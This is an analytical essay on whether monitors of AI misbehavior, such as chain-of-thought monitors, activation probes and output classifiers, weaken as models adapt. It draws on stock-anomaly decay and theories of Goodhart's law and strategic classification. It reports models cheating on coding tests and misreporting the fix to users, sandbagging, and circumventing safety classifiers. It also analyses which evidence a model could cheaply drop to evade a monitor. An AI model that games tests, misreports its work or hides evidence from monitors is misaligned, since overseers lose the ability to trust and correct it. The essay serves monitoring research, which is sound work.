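# Do Detectors of AI Misbehavior Lose Power as the Monitored Systems Adapt?

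## What a detector is and how its power is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, sometimes misbehave. A model may tamper with the tests that grade its code instead of solving the problem (reward hacking), underperform on purpose when someone measures its abilities (sandbagging), or work around a security restriction to finish a job. A detector is any method that flags misbehavior by an AI system. It may examine the model's words, its actions or the numbers inside its network, or put the model in a test situation to see how it behaves.

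A detector that works today may work less well next year because the system it monitors can change. Developers keep retraining their models, sometimes against a detector's verdicts, and a model can learn from its training data that a detector exists. Stock markets offer a parallel with decades of records. An anomaly is a pattern in stock data that has predicted returns beyond what standard risk models explain. Economists can measure an anomaly's return before and after the study describing it is published, which shows how much of the signal remains once people who can trade on it know about it.

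### What each kind of detector reads

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report that drew on 25 expert interviews about AI oversight. The report divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Other AI models already do much of this work. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that companies, third-party organizations and governments use them as monitors in training, evaluation and deployment.

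The most discussed kind of monitor reads a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a modern reasoning model writes out before answering. The model learns to write it through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely. When the reward depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning text, training favors whatever reasoning helps the model reach a good answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect an informative CoT, because the text is useful for reaching the answer and its content isn't penalized.

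A CoT monitor, usually a second language model, reads a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommends further work on the method but acknowledges that, like all known oversight methods, it misses some misbehavior. Two transcripts in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, show why. In both, a model faced an impossible coding task and cheated to make the tests pass. In one, the CoT calls the trick "arguably cheating". In the other, the CoT has no such admission, and the model told the user that it had implemented the fix.

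Other monitors read actions. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compare three scopes. A CoT-only monitor reads only the reasoning. An action-only monitor reads only the tool calls, tool responses and final answer. This was probably the usual arrangement before reasoning models, and it would be the fallback if future models stopped reasoning in text. An all-messages monitor reads everything, and OpenAI generally uses this kind. Across their tests, CoT-only monitors did substantially better than action-only monitors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all tool-using work by that model, and the internal version of the monitoring system pages people who can stop a job.

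A probe uses the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while producing its output. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results into one score. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. The best probes performed as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost.

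An output classifier checks what the model is about to send to the user. Anthropic's first such system classified users' inputs and the model's outputs separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its successor, in which a single classifier checks the answer together with the question. This change cut successful attacks by more than half in tests by human attackers. In the final design, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

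Google DeepMind's probes and Anthropic's classifiers both guard against users who want dangerous help, so the attackers who adapt to them are mostly human. With a CoT monitor for sabotage or cheating, the model itself may adapt. Evidence about one case therefore applies only partly to the other.

In red-team tests, people or programs try to provoke misbehavior instead of waiting for it. In September 2026 AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Some red-team tests use a fixed set of prompts, while in adaptive tests the attacker reads each reply and adjusts. For the adaptive tests in the Astra card, OpenAI allowed the attacker *n* attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing *n*.

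Red-team results also cannot show what share of a system's vulnerabilities the testers found, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability from more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and called this a detection rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate measures how often the search succeeded, and a low rate could mean either that the defenses were strong or that the testers were weak.

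### Measures of power

When a detector judges individual cases, its performance can be measured, at least in principle, as shares of those cases. The *detection rate*, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad, which is what a person reviewing the flags cares about.

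Precision depends on something outside the detector: how common misbehavior is. If π stands for the share of cases that are bad,

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)).

As π shrinks, false alarms from the large pool of harmless cases come to outnumber the true detections. The same problem affects F1, a score that averages precision and detection rate. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) describes a hypothetical monitor that catches 99% of misbehavior at a 1% false-alarm rate on each of five models. F1 is 0.99 for the model that cheats in 90% of cases and 0.66 for the model that cheats in 1% of cases (the post prints 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66). F1 therefore makes the best-behaved model look the hardest to monitor, although the monitor works equally well on all five.

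Guan and colleagues therefore use a measure without π in it:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

The second factor is the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag. The name g-mean² refers to the square of the geometric mean of the two factors. A detector that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. False alarms were often so rare in their tests that g-mean² stayed close to the detection rate.

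Because g-mean² is a single number, it doesn't show which of its factors changed. A detector that catches 64% of misbehavior with no false alarms has the same g-mean² as one that catches 80% and wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases. In one setting from *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the monitor's detection rate rose by 11 points when the experimenters nudged the model explicitly instead of implicitly, yet g-mean² barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.496, because false alarms also rose. To tell whether a detector has lost power, readers need the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

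All of these measures require knowing which cases were bad. Sometimes the outcome is enough to tell. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model cheated. Often a single response isn't enough, so researchers run the same question many times with and without a planted cue, such as a hint toward one answer. If the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the cue and 20% without it, the cue accounts for at least 40 of the 60 percentage points, so a useful monitor should flag at least two-thirds of the hinted answers in the runs with the cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses this method. It also counts false alarms separately in the runs with and without the cue, so that a monitor cannot score well by avoiding false alarms only in the runs without it. The resulting detection rate is an estimate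 that depends on another estimate, the size of the cue's effect, and small samples can distort it badly.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work, 100 of which contain misbehavior. A detector catches 90% of the bad transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 bad transcripts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/189, or 48%.

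If the detection rate fell by 58%, the average decline in returns after publication in the best-known study of stock anomalies, the detector would catch about 38 bad transcripts instead of 90. False alarms would stay at 99, so precision would drop to 28%, and 62 bad transcripts would go undetected instead of 10.

The developer could respond by lowering the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. How many more false alarms this causes depends on how the scores are distributed. This example assumes normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless transcripts and on *d* for bad ones. A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.326. For 90% of bad transcripts to score above it, their average must be 1.282 higher, so *d* = 3.608. After the fall, only 38% score above the same threshold, so their average is 0.311 below it and *d* = 2.015. To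 catch 90% again, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 2.015 − 1.282 = 0.733, which would flag about 23% of harmless transcripts.

| | Before | After the fall | Threshold lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | 90 | 38 | 90 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 | 99 | 99 | about 2,290 |
| Precision | 48% | 28% | 4% |
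| g-mean² | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Lowering the threshold restores most of the lost g-mean², but a reviewer now has to open about 26 transcripts to find one real case, up from two. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), another common summary, reflects even less of the damage. It is the chance that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random harmless one, and in this example it falls only from 0.995 to 0.92.

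Real misbehavior can be much rarer than 1%. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 flagged fewer than 0.01% of completions for attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. The true rate may be higher, because monitoring can miss attempts. If 1 transcript in 10,000 were bad, even the original detector in the example would have a precision below 1%.

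This explains why developers care so much about false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their probe, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It also explains two-stage designs, in which a first detector that needs little computation can raise many false alarms as long as a slower, more accurate one rechecks its flags before anything happens to the user. Each recheck takes computing time, however.

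### Why a measured detection rate can fall

A measured detection rate can fall for five reasons: selection bias in the first estimate, a changed mix of cases, training pressure, knowledge of the detector, and greater capability unrelated to the detector. Only training pressure and knowledge of the detector count as adaptation, meaning a change in the monitored system that the detector caused.

Selection bias can make a detector seem to lose power when it hasn't. Say a team tries 20 detectors on 50 bad cases, and each of them truly catches 80%. By luck, the best of the 20 will score about 90%. The team picks that one, tests it on new cases and sees 80%, because luck had inflated the first score. A team can avoid this error by choosing a detector on one set of data and measuring its power on another. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained each probe from 100 random starting points, picked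 the best on validation data and reported its errors on separate test data.

The way test problems are selected can also make a detector appear to lose power when it hasn't. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a sandbagging test in which g-mean² had seemed to drop late in a reinforcement learning run, a drop that a reader could easily have taken for the model learning to hide. Their original method kept every problem on which the planted cue appeared to have any positive effect. With 30 samples per condition, about half of the problems with no real effect pass that filter by chance. Late in the run, the model was mostly not sandbagging on the problems that passed, so the monitor was penalized for not detecting sandbagging that hadn't occurred. When the team used one part of the samples to select problems and the rest to measure g-mean²,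 too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a value.

A change in the mix of cases can lower a detection rate far more than chance can. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed about 10% of attack prompts when the prompts were short and 88% when they were long. If attacks went from all short to half long, its overall detection rate would fall from 90% to about 51%, even if no one tried to evade it. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the misses on long attacks to about 1%, at 22 times the training cost. Reporting the detection rate separately for each type of case reveals this kind of fall.

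Training pressure arises when the detector's verdict, or something that correlates with it, feeds into the reward. A model that gets less reward whenever a monitor flags it can get more by no longer misbehaving, or through obfuscation, where the misbehavior continues but the evidence disappears. The reward is the same either way. Guan and colleagues explain that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong optimization pressure directly on its models' chains of thought. To find out whether a training run has removed the misbehavior or only the evidence, researchers need another way to detect it, such as a held-out detector not used in training.

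A model can behave differently if it knows about the detector, even without further training. It may find a mention of monitoring in its instructions, recall documents about monitoring from its training data, or notice that a situation looks like a test. Such clues are hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sealed-off environment on the institute's research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. The cleanest way to test the effect of this knowledge is to give the same model the same task with and without information about the detector.

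Greater capability can reduce the evidence even if nobody trains against the detector and the model knows nothing about it. OpenAI points out that a larger network does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can take place in the activations and less in the text. Smaller models may also use their chain of thought less effectively, so the effect of size could go either way. An unwritten step often does no harm. For example, an agent that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication hides nothing from a monitor that can multiply. But detection becomes harder when the missing step would have revealed the misbehavior. Training that penalizes long reasoning can also reduce the evidence, whether or not a detector exists. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would compare a stronger and a weaker model, neither of which has had contact with the detector. This is rarely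 possible with released models because developers tend to change size, data and training methods from one model to the next.

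## What theory predicts about detectors under pressure

### How much selection bias explains

A simple formula gives the size of the apparent loss that selection bias causes. Suppose a team tests many candidate detectors. Each has a true signal strength, and each measurement adds a random error. Assume that the true strengths follow a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², and that the errors are independent of them and follow a normal distribution with variance σ². A candidate that measures *m* then has an expected true strength of

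τ² / (τ² + σ²) × *m*.

The measured strengths have variance τ² + σ², and the fraction is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split for optimization against a noisy score. Some of the optimization finds better candidates and some finds errors that raise the score, in proportion to the two variances. If the variances are equal, the winner loses half of its measured strength at the next test, even without any adaptation.

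How close real cases come to one half depends on the sample size and how much the candidates differ. In the worked example above, *d* is the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of bad and harmless transcripts. With 25 bad transcripts and many more harmless ones, a measurement of *d* has a standard error of about 1/√25 = 0.2. If the candidates are small variations on a weak idea, and their true separations have a standard deviation of only 0.2 around zero, a variant with a measured separation of 0.6 has a true separation of about 0.3 on average. If the true separations have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 1/1.04, so the winner's true separation is about 4% below its measured one. Stock anomalies seem closer to the second case. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) puts the correction at roughly 10% of the original return, as the formula gives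 when true returns vary three times as widely as the errors.

When the candidates' average strength isn't zero, the estimates shrink toward that average instead. All 20 detectors in the earlier example had a true catch rate of 80% on bad cases, so τ² was zero and the winner's whole lead over 80% was luck.

A team can estimate the fraction from its own results. The variance of all the measured strengths is τ² + σ², so the team can calculate σ² from the sample size and subtract it to get τ². Geneticists, who call this bias the winner's curse, use a more general version. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes Tweedie's formula, which corrects each measured effect using only the distribution of all the measured effects. Both methods work only if the team kept the results of the detectors it didn't select.

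### Goodhart's law in four variants

Selection bias is also the mildest form of a more general problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For a detector, the measure is the absence of flags and the goal is the absence of misbehavior. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal.

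Regressional Goodhart is the selection bias just described. It affects every imperfect measure but does limited harm, because a better score still means a better result on average. Gao and colleagues optimized GPT-3 models against a learned score, and the true quality of the answers first rose and then fell. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise can't produce that fall alone, so they attributed most of it to a second variant, extremal Goodhart.

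In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A detector has the same problem when a model starts producing transcripts unlike any the detector learned from. This can happen because someone trained the model against the detector or because the model became more capable. The damage depends on the detector's rare large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether further optimization is useless or harmful, and that harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail.

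Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure or on one of its causes. A chain-of-thought monitor relies on a model's intention to cheat showing up in its reasoning text, which then triggers a flag. A developer who rewards clean-looking reasoning intervenes on that text. The flags then stop depending on what the model does, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant name one form after a story from colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. A penalty for being flagged creates the same kind of incentive during training. The model doesn't have to plan anything, since the training algorithm reinforces whatever raised the reward. In the other form, the agent acts on its knowledge of which measure the regulator will use, without any incentive from the regulator.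 A model that knows about its monitor could do this. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

All four variants of Goodhart's law can lower a measured detection rate, but regressional Goodhart does so without any change in the model, and extremal Goodhart counts as adaptation only if the detector caused the shift to new conditions.

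### When hiding is worth the cost

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much a measure degrades when it becomes a target. Some measures remain useful as targets for decades, and the theory of strategic classification offers a reason. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a classifier. The other player sees it and may change a case's features before the case is classified, at a cost that depends on the change. Acceptance is worth +1 to the second player and rejection −1, so passing instead of failing gains 2. The second player therefore changes a case only if the change costs less than 2.

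Their example of a signal that is easy to manipulate is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts success at school. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books without reading them. A link to malware in a spam message is hard to manipulate, because the message is pointless without it.

The outcome depends sharply on how hard it is to lower a score, as a small example shows. Suppose a detector gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and flags scores of 5 or more. Harmless transcripts score 0 to 4. Of 100 bad transcripts, 20 get each score from 6 to 10. To avoid being flagged, a transcript that scores 6 must lose two points and one that scores 10 must lose six.

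| Cost of removing one point | Bad transcripts that change | Detection rate afterwards | Threshold that catches all 100 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | all | 0% | none above zero |
| 0.5 | those that scored 6 or 7 | 60% | 3 |
| 1.5 | none | 100% | 5, as before |

When lowering a transcript's score costs 0.2 a point, even the most suspicious transcript can avoid detection at a cost of 1.2. At 1.5 a point, even the smallest reduction that avoids detection costs 3, which is more than it gains. The developer's response matters only in the middle row. If the developer lowers the threshold to 3, a transcript that scored 6 would have to lose four points at a cost of exactly 2, which is no longer worthwhile. Harmless transcripts that scored 3 or 4 would now trigger false alarms, but they can also lower their scores, at a cost of 1 at most. If the pressure acts only on bad transcripts, the harmless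 ones keep their scores, and the developer recovers detections but gets more false alarms.

For a model in training, the main disadvantage of changing the evidence is the task reward it would lose. A sentence such as "I'll just make the tests pass" may contribute nothing to the result, and then the model can drop it without losing reward. But if the evidence is an edited test file, the model can't leave the file alone and still benefit from the cheat. Similarly, the costs of arbitrage limit how far traders in stock markets can exploit a published anomaly.

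Anticipating adaptation can work well when the designer knows how hard each signal is to change. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced a test by Hardt and colleagues on real data. Gaming reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained without accounting for it from 81% to about 54%, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained with correct assumptions about how hard each signal was to change reached about 80%. However, the experiment's design specified that difficulty. Nobody knows how hard it is for a language model to change each kind of evidence it leaves, so experiments have to determine which signals are easy to change.

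Even when a designer knows the costs of adapting, a good classifier can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value assigned to the new state and one assigned to the old. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. They also doubted that secrecy is a lasting defense, since information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions.

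### What repeated retraining converges to

A developer whose detector has weakened can retrain it on fresh cases, and then the monitored system may adapt again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied where this loop ends. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts, and they show that strategic classification is a special case. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises when a detector with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the parameters that do best on the cases produced under the previous detector:

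θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes average loss on D(θₜ).

A detector is *performatively stable* if this step leaves it unchanged.

Whether repeated retraining converges depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of cases can move for a given change in the detector. The other two describe the loss, which is the penalty for errors that retraining minimizes. Its upward curvature is at least γ (strong convexity), and β limits how fast its slope can change (smoothness). If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable detector, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that detector by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

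Above the limit, retraining can cycle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A monitor would alternate in the same way if it could look for only one of two signs of misbehavior and the model always switched to the other.

A detector can converge and still be weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, every stable detector lies close to the best one available given how the system responds, but that best one may be poor. In the cheap-signal row of the table, no threshold catches the bad transcripts without flagging everything, so even a stable detector would be useless there.

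The theorem also fits modern AI only loosely. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the guarantee disappears if any one of the assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) recovers part of the guarantee. Under its own limit on sensitivity, retraining gets within some distance of a stable classifier, and that distance shrinks as the network's approximation error does. The assumption that D is fixed, so that the same detector always faces the same cases, seems harder to rescue. Developers replace their models every few months, and a detector that was stable against one model is not guaranteed to be stable against its successor.

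In the paper's loan simulation, applicants shift each feature they can change in proportion to the weight the classifier puts on it. This detail applies more easily to detectors of AI misbehavior. The more a detector relies on a single sign that the monitored system can change, the further that sign should move.

### Selecting a model and training it

A developer can use a detector's verdict in two ways, which the theories so far do not distinguish. The developer can include the verdict in the reward during training, or run the detector only at the end and discard models that fail. Matt MacDermott argued that the two have very different results in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He imagines a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, one that has the goals its developers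 intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to fool, in that a tiny change to a misaligned model's parameters would make the model pass.

Suppose 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model that passes is aligned. Aligned models that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all models, and misaligned ones that pass make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so the probability is 50%. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, the easiest change that makes a misaligned model pass is a tiny one that leaves it misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the probability of alignment probably stays near 10%. MacDermott presents the 50% figure as a mathematical consequence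 of the setup and the 10% figure as an intuition about how training behaves.

The amount of pressure differs too. Researchers often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become and averages it over the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If someone draws *n* outputs and keeps the best, an output that beats a fraction *u* of the original distribution becomes *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the average works out to

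ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats.

For *n* = 10 this is 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.40 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It is nearly exact when a model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with long transcripts. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true figure never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

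Choosing the best of ten outputs can make any given output at most ten times as likely. If obfuscated misbehavior makes up 1 in 10,000 of a model's outputs, selection raises it to 1 in 1,000 at most. Gradient training has no such cap because it adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each starting from the model that the last one produced. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model's divergence from the original grew roughly with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning, while under best-of-*n* it grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Making the 1-in-10,000 behavior nearly certain requires a divergence of at least about ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats. Best-of-*n* would need an *n* of about 27,000 to reach that divergence.

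Gao and colleagues found, however, that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same effect, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. KL divergence does limit how large the effect can be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that *K* nats can raise the average true reward by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations if rewards start out normally distributed. The same limit applies to shifts in any normally distributed score, including a detector's. In the worked example, the average score of bad transcripts fell by 1.59 standard deviations, and the detection rate fell from 90% to 38%. A shift that large requires at least about 1.3 nats, slightly less than best-of-ten sampling produces.

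So selection also makes a detector less likely to catch misbehavior. If someone keeps whichever of ten misbehaving transcripts looks least suspicious to the detector, a detector that catches 90% of such transcripts will flag the chosen one only if it would have flagged all ten. If its errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The advantage of selection over training against the detector is that the developer can calculate this loss in advance from the detector's original error rates, which no longer apply after such training.

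Aouad and colleagues also found that the useful amount of pressure depends on how much data the score was learned from. In their model, the gain stops growing once *K* passes roughly the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to learn the score. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit this closely. If detectors behave like reward scores, more labeled examples will help them withstand more pressure, but the improvement will be slow, because going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles the logarithm.

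MacDermott concedes that his numbers are generous. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter objected that the ideas on the list would probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes now gets an aligned one about 35% of the time instead of 50%, because if none of the ideas work, every model that passes is misaligned. Each model that fails along the way is also evidence that none of them work.

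A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the advice to keep detectors out of training. It writes Bayes' rule in odds:

odds of alignment after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test.

Training against the test may push the bracketed term toward 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test, for example by steering a model early, while it is still too weak to fool anyone. In MacDermott's setup, training would be the better choice if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50%, even if the developer then learned nothing from the test. I find no flaw in this arithmetic, but whether real training raises the share that much is an empirical question.

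Both posts accept that training on a test makes it a worse test, but they differ on whether the training is worth that loss.

### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it merely writes

How much a model loses by hiding its reasoning from a CoT monitor depends on why it writes that reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes tasks where a model can't succeed without writing its reasoning down from tasks where it could, and does so only out of habit.

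This necessity comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upward. A result computed in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads it. Any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which works as the model's memory.

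In the terms of strategic classification, habitual reasoning is a signal that is easier to manipulate than necessary reasoning, because a model loses nothing by dropping a habitual remark but fails the task if it drops a necessary step. A monitor that catches misbehavior through habitual remarks can be very accurate until something pressures the model to drop them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of reasoning the monitor relies on, and the paper notes that existing tests of CoT faithfulness don't separate the two. One way to find out is to test whether the model still succeeds at the task without a chain of thought.

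Some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning, but this requirement gives monitors limited protection. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part could be short enough to stay in the activations. Models write readable reasoning because they learned from human language, and training could in principle give the words other meanings that people can't read. Some serious harms may not need long reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. As models do more in their activations, fewer tasks require written steps, and designs that reason entirely in activations could remove the requirement.

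### Predictions to test

If selection bias explains a detector's loss of power, the loss should appear in the first test on fresh data, before the monitored system has had any contact with the detector, and it shouldn't grow afterwards. Stock data suit this check well because economists can measure an anomaly's return between the end of the original sample and publication.

Including a detector in the training reward should weaken it more than it weakens a held-out detector that reads different evidence. A held-out detector that reads the same text should weaken too, because training has changed the text. If all of these detectors stop flagging misbehavior and the outcomes also contain less cheating, training has removed the misbehavior and not just the evidence of it. Detectors should also lose more power as optimization increases, from a small loss after choosing among a few models to a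 large one after a long reinforcement learning run.

The evidence that is easiest to remove should disappear first. Telltale remarks should go before the reasoning a model needs, and that reasoning should go before the harmful action itself. Information about a monitor should make evidence disappear in the same order, but only in models capable enough to use it.

Retraining a detector should restore most of its power if the system can shift only a little in response, but it should have to be repeated endlessly if the system can switch freely between signs of misbehavior. The strongest evidence against these predictions would be a detector that remains part of the reward throughout a long training run, relies on evidence the system could remove without any loss, and still catches as large a share of the remaining misbehavior as it did at the start.

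## How fast published trading anomalies shrink, and why

Stock returns can help separate selection bias from adaptation. Few traders know about an anomaly before it is published, so a drop in its returns between the end of the original data and publication should come mainly from selection bias. A further drop after publication needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is that traders have adapted.

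### How economists measure an anomaly

An anomaly's return is the return on a long-short portfolio. Each month, economists rank stocks by a characteristic that investors could have known at the time, such as how much a company's assets grew last year. They buy the fifth of stocks at the end of the ranking that has done well in the past and short the fifth at the other end. Shorting a stock means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. If the stocks they bought gain 1.2% in a month and the stocks they shorted gain 0.6%, the portfolio earns 0.6%, or 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Movements of the whole market largely cancel out because they affect both sides.

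Anomaly returns are very noisy. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, put the typical standard deviation at 350 basis points a month. The average over *n* months has a standard error of 350/√*n* basis points. Over 27 years that is about 19 basis points, small enough to detect an anomaly that earns 58 basis points a month. Over five years the standard error is about 45, too large to tell whether a single anomaly has shrunk. Researchers therefore estimate decay by averaging over many anomalies.

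### A fall in two steps

The best-known estimate comes from McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*. They took 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies, rebuilt each one as a long-short portfolio and compared its returns over three periods: the original study's sample (323 months on average), the time between the end of that sample and publication (56 months), and the time after publication (156 months). The average portfolio earned 58.2 basis points a month in the original sample. Compared with that, it earned 15.0 basis points (26%) less between the end of the sample and publication, and 33.7 basis points (58%) less after publication.

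An anomaly that earned 100 basis points in the original data would therefore earn 74 before publication and 42 after it. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 of the 58 lost points to selection bias and related statistical errors, and at least 32 to traders who learned about the anomaly from the research.

The 26 points are a maximum for selection bias because some traders learn about an anomaly before a journal publishes the study. On average, drafts had been online for about a year by publication. Short sellers also seem to have known about the anomalies early. In the original samples, short interest (the share of a company's stock that traders have sold short) was 0.14 percentage points higher for the stocks a strategy based on the anomaly would sell than for those it would buy. That gap had doubled before publication, and afterwards it was more than three times its original size. If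 such trading caused some of the early fall, selection bias accounts for less than 26 points and trading for more than 32.

The true selection bias could be larger than 26 points, because a one-time gain in the months before publication may hide part of it. When traders discover an underpriced stock, their buying raises its price, and the long-short portfolio profits from that increase once before the anomaly weakens. *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* (Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden, 2025) cites evidence from Pénasse that this effect makes returns unusually high around the end of the original sample and just after publication.

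McLean and Pontiff's year-by-year estimates fit this possibility. In the first year after the original sample, returns were no lower than before. They then fell by more than 20 basis points and stayed there through the first two years after publication. They were 41 and 43 basis points below the original level in the third and fourth years, 21 below in the fifth, and 34 below after that. Selection bias alone would have lowered returns by its full amount in the first year of new data. However, each yearly figure rests on few observations, and McLean and Pontiff advise caution.

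The main result is also subject to sampling error. The difference between 15.0 and 33.7 basis points has a *p*-value of 0.024, which implies a standard error of about 8 basis points on the difference of 18.7. A 95% interval for the 32 percentage points attributed to publication therefore runs from roughly 4 to 60. Weighting each predictor equally gives falls of 31% and 55%, which reduces the share attributed to publication from 32 points to 24.

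### Signs of informed trading

Other changes in the market suggest that traders did respond to publication. Trading volume in an anomaly's stocks rose by about 19% after publication, on top of the general growth in trading. Before publication, an anomaly's return moved by about 0.75% for each 1% move in the average return of other unpublished anomalies. After publication, that figure fell below 0.1%, while the corresponding figure for published anomalies rose from zero to about 0.64%. We would expect this switch if the same funds trade all the published anomalies and adjust their positions together, but selection bias would not explain it.

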